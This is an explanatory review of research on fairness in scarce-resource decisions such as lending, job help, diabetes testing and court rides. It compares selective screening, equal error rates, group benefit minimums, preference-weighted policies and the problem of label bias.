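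The case for expansion is stronger when the resource is scarcer, because when most people would benefit, helping two of them usually does more good than working out which one would benefit more. Perdomo limits this result to programs where most people would benefit, such as vaccination or tutoring. It applies less well to loans. In the German Credit simulation, 40% of blind loans to the targeted group do harm, so information is useful for ruling people out as well as for ranking them.

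In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) ask the same question about programs that try to reach people in greatest need. They used records on 274,515 German jobseekers to predict who would stay unemployed longest. Their model explained 15% of the variation, which is normal for predictions about people's lives. About 15% of spells of unemployment lasted more than a year, but an employment office would have to offer help to about 40% of all jobseekers to reach three quarters of those at highest risk.

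At that level of accuracy, adding capacity generally helped more than improving the predictions by the same amount. With a decision tree simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper, an office would reach only 1% to 8% fewer of the people at risk than with the full model, and it could make up the difference by helping a few more people. In the theoretical analysis, improving the predictions is clearly better than adding capacity when the existing predictions explain almost nothing or are already nearly perfect.

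Neither paper is really an argument against selective screening. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated better prediction by shrinking every error in the same proportion, so most of the improvement went to people whose outcome was never in doubt, whereas the 2020 method acquires information only where it might change a decision. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also found that the first improvement was most valuable when predictions explain nothing, as when a lender knows only an applicant's group average. Even then, an office that could help only a very small share of jobseekers did better to expand its capacity before improving its predictions.

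In the German Credit simulation, a lender that could not screen would need to make about 18 more loans to the other group to raise its total from $102,000 to $119,000. Under the simulation's assumptions, being able to screen is therefore worth about as much as $18,000 of extra funding, or a 12% larger budget.

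## Why set a minimum benefit for each group instead of equal error rates?

Cai and colleagues protect a group by guaranteeing it a minimum total benefit. Researchers who study fair algorithms more often call for error-rate parity, which means that a decision rule makes a given kind of mistake equally often in each group. In lending, a false negative is refusing someone who would have repaid, and a false positive is lending to someone who defaults. The false negative rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender refuses. In the earlier example with 50 loans and two equally creditworthy groups, about 60 people in each group would repay. The lender refuses 15 of them in group A and all 60 in group B, so its false negative rates are 25% and 100%.

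Missing information causes this gap, so a lender could try to close it by gathering more. Researchers at MIT proposed this before the 2020 paper appeared.

### Gathering information until errors are equal

A lender that cannot learn more about applicants can equalize one error rate by moving a group's cutoff. To equalize both rates, a standard method makes some decisions at random in the group for which the model is more accurate. In *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018) object that this wastes information and makes one group worse off without helping the other. They would instead collect more facts about people who are hard to classify. In one version of their method, the number of questions depends on a person's group. In another, the questions continue until the estimated probability passes an upper or lower limit, or until more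 questions stop helping.

They tried this on four public datasets, including one of 70,305 Mexican households, where the task was to identify the poor ones. Urban households were easier to classify than rural ones, but asking each group a different number of questions could equalize both error rates. For the same total number of questions, this method generally produced fewer errors than randomization, and tailoring the questions to individuals usually did better still. But in US income data, no division of the questions between white and non-white people equalized both rates.

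Bakker, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Reasonable Doubt*, make the best argument for this approach. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove its case, and they think that a decision maker should likewise carry the "burden of uncertainty". An applicant with an unusual background should not face a higher risk of a mistaken refusal just because the lender has less on file. The lender should therefore keep collecting facts until every decision is equally likely to be wrong. For a target error β, it stops when the estimated probability reaches either of these limits:

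```
1/2 ± 1/2 · √(1 − 2β)
```

Here β is the average gap between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). If β is 0.18, the limits are 90% and 10%, and a yes-or-no decision at either limit is wrong one time in ten.

The lender can apply this rule without knowing anyone's group. In the Mexican data, it collected more facts about rural households without using the rural label, and it balanced accuracy and equality better than asking everyone the same number of questions. It worked less well when the target error was low, because many people ran out of useful questions before reaching a limit.

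Being equally sure about everyone doesn't equalize false negative rates. Suppose half of one group and a fifth of another would repay, and the lender investigates each person until it estimates their chance of repaying at 90% or 10%. It then refuses 10% of would-be repayers in the first group and about 44% in the second. To remove this difference, Bakker and colleagues have to use group labels and set stricter limits for the second group, and so ask its members more questions.

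Cai and colleagues were responding to the 2018 paper and a 2019 workshop paper by Bakker and others, and they describe three ways their approach differs. They set a minimum benefit for each group because equalizing error rates can harm the people it is supposed to protect. Their lender decides once whether to check each person, instead of asking one question after another. They also put information and loans in the same budget, whereas the MIT researchers limit only the information.

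The two approaches can therefore lead a lender to investigate different people. Suppose the lender funds anyone whose chance of repaying is above 80%, and a check might move an applicant from 50% to 40% or 60%. The lender would keep investigating under Bakker and colleagues' method, but would save the money under Cai and colleagues' method because neither result leads to a loan. If an applicant at 90% might fall to 75%, the lender would stop under Bakker and colleagues' method but might pay for the check under Cai and colleagues' method.

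### How equal error rates can hurt both groups

In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Goel and his coauthors (Chohlas-Wood, Coots et al., 2023) illustrate the harm with the example of deciding which patients to test for diabetes. Patients typically benefit from the test if their risk is above 1.5%. The researchers estimated risk from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity, using data on 18,000 people in a US health survey. If doctors test everyone above 1.5%, they miss 1.7% of White patients who have diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients who do.

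Doctors could make both rates 0.7% by using a cutoff of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. But both groups would be worse off, because a White patient with a 1% risk would take a test that does more harm than good on average, and an Asian patient with a 2% risk would miss a worthwhile one.

The original error rates differ even though doctors apply the same cutoff to everyone. About 24% of White patients have a diabetes risk below 1.5%, compared with 7% of Asian patients, so a larger share of the White patients with diabetes had looked low-risk. An error rate depends on how risk is spread within a group as well as on how doctors treat people with the same risk.

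This argument against equalizing error rates is strong for diabetes testing but not decisive for loans. Diabetes tests are not scarce, so testing one patient does not prevent testing another. When there are only 50 loans, equalizing error rates moves loans from one group to the other, and some people may find that worthwhile even if total benefit falls.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also think comparing error rates is useful when there is no reason to expect a task to be harder for one group. They mention speech recognition systems that made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers, probably because the training data contained too little speech from Black speakers. Thin credit files are a mixed case, since missing records explain only part of the difference in how well scores predict default. A gap in error rates is a good reason for a lender to look for missing information,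 but closing the gap completely may not be worth the cost.

### Formal criteria when there is not enough for everyone

In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) defend formal fairness criteria for scarce resources, though not the usual ones. They start from the same problem as Cai and colleagues, that a group whose strongest candidates are easier to identify may get almost everything. They note that a city would not want all the children in its gifted program to come from one school.

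Requiring equal false negative rates can greatly reduce the number of loans repaid. In the example with 50 loans, the lender would have to give 20 to group A and 30 to group B, which would lower expected repayments from 45 to 36. An even split would produce 37.5. Under this rule, the group that the lender knows less about gets more loans because more of its loans go to people who don't repay. Bachmat and Livni Navon find that this happens in many natural cases where the groups are equally creditworthy.

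Requiring equal error rates can greatly reduce the number of people who benefit. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 people, 100 of whom would benefit from a grant, and the budget covers 100 grants. The decision maker can identify exactly who would benefit in the first group but can only guess in the second. Funding only the first group helps 100 people. Equalizing false negative rates requires giving about 99 grants to random members of the second group, so only about two people benefit in total.

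Bachmat and Livni Navon propose two criteria that limit the loss:

- Proportional fairness maximizes the product of the groups' benefits instead of the sum, so leaving either group with almost nothing is very costly.
- A looser version of equal opportunity counts only the people whom the decision maker could have reached by spending everything on their group.

In the example with 100 grants, both criteria give 50 grants to each group and help about 50 people. This is still a large sacrifice, but it is far better than helping only two people.

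Their analysis takes the decision maker's information as given. If the lender with 50 loans could identify the strong applicants in both groups, it could split the loans evenly without losing any repayments, which would also equalize the false negative rates. Its only added expense would be the checks. Good screening therefore reduces the disagreement between supporters and critics of parity, and the choice of criterion matters mainly for whatever gap remains. A group minimum set too high can sacrifice as many repayments as parity, but the Pareto frontier at least shows the loss beforehand.

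### From group minimums to stated preferences

Goel later applied the same way of thinking to other decisions. In *Adaptive Sampling Strategies*, Cai and colleagues move from buying facts about applicants to buying training data. Their main illustration is a model that detects deforestation in satellite images of four countries. The developer has $1,000, and each labeled image costs $1, except in country 3, where it costs $2. Images from one country also help the model somewhat in the others. Performance improves with the square root of the amount of useful data:

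| Plan | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal number of images | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Equal performance | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest average | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |

Under the plan with the highest average, the developer buys 500 images from country 1, 500 from country 4 and none from the others. Country 2 still does better than when the developer buys the same number of images everywhere, because buying equal numbers means spending a lot on expensive images from country 3. But countries 2 and 3 both do worse than under equal performance. A developer who cares especially about them could give them more weight, so the average of 21.4 is the best result only for someone who values all four countries equally.

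Cai and colleagues also explain that a preference for equality can favor a plan that is worse for every group. Suppose one plan gives three groups scores of 1, 1 and 1, and another gives them 2, 3 and 4. If the developer subtracts a large enough penalty for inequality, the first plan ranks higher. They suggest valuing improvements more when a group's performance is low, which favors the worst-off group without ever rejecting a plan that is better for all.

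The group with worse predictions is also not always the one that needs help. In a simulation of genetic risk scores, the settings happened to make the scores less useful for people of European descent, although real scores tend to work less well for people of African descent. Always buying data for the group with the worse scores meant buying only European data. People of African descent lost a lot of potential benefit, and people of European descent gained very little.

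In *Learning to Be Fair* (2021, later published in *Management Science*), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues start with people's preferences. Their example is a public defender's office that can pay for some clients' rides to court. Missing a court date can lead to arrest and jail. Using records from Santa Clara County, California, they simulated a program that spends $80,000 where it would raise attendance most per dollar. It would spend an average of $7.40 per White client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse and their rides cost more.

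Stakeholders first decide how much they value attendance and how much they dislike unequal spending. The value of a policy is then

```
average value of outcomes
   − Σ over groups g of  λ_g · | average spending on group g − average spending overall |
```

where a larger λ_g means that people are willing to give up more attendance for equal spending. Another linear program finds the best policy within the budget. When nobody knows whom the rides would help, the office can run an experiment and shift rides toward promising uses as results come in.

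The 2020 paper kept preferences for particular groups out of the utilities. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues include them, and suggest estimating them by asking people to choose between possible outcomes. The newer approach can recommend a single policy, but the quality of the recommendation depends on how accurately those preferences are estimated.

### When more information makes predictions worse

The 2020 model assumes that new information always makes the lender's estimates more accurate on average. Goel's later work identifies an exception, label bias, which is a mismatch between the recorded outcome a model predicts and the real outcome of interest. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, study models that use arrests as a proxy for crimes.

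Imagine that two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighborhood itself has little effect on crime, that person is also less likely to commit another crime. But a model that includes neighborhood will correctly predict more future arrests for that person and label them as more dangerous.

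Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition under which adding a new fact to a model makes its predictions of the true outcome worse. This happens when the fact enters the prediction linearly and, among people who are alike on the model's other inputs, is positively related to the recorded outcome but negatively related to the true one, or the reverse. Random errors in the records do not cause this problem, so a lender doesn't need perfect records for more information to help.

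They found the same pattern in a synthetic version of real health records. Many US health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting medical costs, but Black patients tend to have lower costs than equally sick White patients because they have less access to care. A model with 150 inputs predicted costs from current health, past costs and demographic details. A simpler model used only the 128 inputs about current health. At every program size, the simpler model selected more Black patients and more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year.

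A lender could make a similar mistake if it predicts the late payments that will appear in a credit file. Of two applicants with the same number of recorded late payments, the one whose landlord reports every lapse has probably missed fewer payments overall. If the lender pays to learn which landlords report, its model may score that applicant as riskier, and the check would make the decision worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample of people and using it to test which facts help. A lender might do better to spend some of its screening budget on that.

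### Duties, value judgments and the law

A supporter of parity may not care that it lowers total benefit. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that someone can see fairness as a duty regardless of the results, but ask such people to be open about the downsides. Their argument is most persuasive when a rule hurts everyone, as in the diabetes example. It is a weaker reply to Bakker and colleagues, because a group minimum doesn't guarantee anything to a particular applicant. Someone the lender refuses without a check gains little from knowing that other people without credit histories got loans.

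Investigating everyone equally thoroughly would use money that could otherwise fund loans, including loans to people in the same group. A lender could compromise by giving every applicant without a credit history one basic check. In the German Credit simulation, that would cost about $28,000 of the $150,000 budget. It would also intrude more on people with thin files. Bakker and colleagues recognize that their method could place a heavier privacy burden on minority communities, although it collects only the information it needs to reach the target error.

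Someone has to choose the utilities and the minimums, which is another objection to this approach, but choosing parity is also a value judgment. In a simulation in *Learning to Be Fair*, equalizing false negative rates was one point on the Pareto frontier, so it was the best choice only for people with one particular set of preferences.

Researchers can ask the public, but people disagree. For *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, researchers asked 144 Americans how to divide rides to court in an imaginary city where Black residents live farther from the courthouse. Giving about 30% of the rides to Black residents would get 730 more people to court, and giving them half would get 710. Only 19% of respondents chose the policy with the highest attendance. An even split was the most popular choice, but many people preferred something else. The researchers treat such answers as one input among several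 and admit it is hard to decide whose preferences should count.

The legal objection concerns cutoffs that differ between groups. Cai and colleagues allow such cutoffs, but their example groups are based on credit history or home ownership. A US lender that set cutoffs by race instead could face serious legal trouble. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that explicit uses of race must often meet a very demanding standard of legal review, and that optimizing for parity between protected groups is unlawful in some contexts.

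Equalizing error rates does not avoid this problem. Equalizing false negatives in the diabetes example requires a separate cutoff for each race. Bakker and colleagues also need group labels to equalize false positives or false negatives, though not to equalize overall error. But when Chohlas-Wood and colleagues removed race and ethnicity from the diabetes model, it failed to recommend testing for nearly 14% of Asian patients who would have benefited, and it recommended unnecessary tests for about 9% of White patients.

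A lender can avoid classifying anyone by race if it sets the minimum for people without credit histories, who are also the group that screening is meant to help. It might still have to defend that choice if it picked the group as a stand-in for race.
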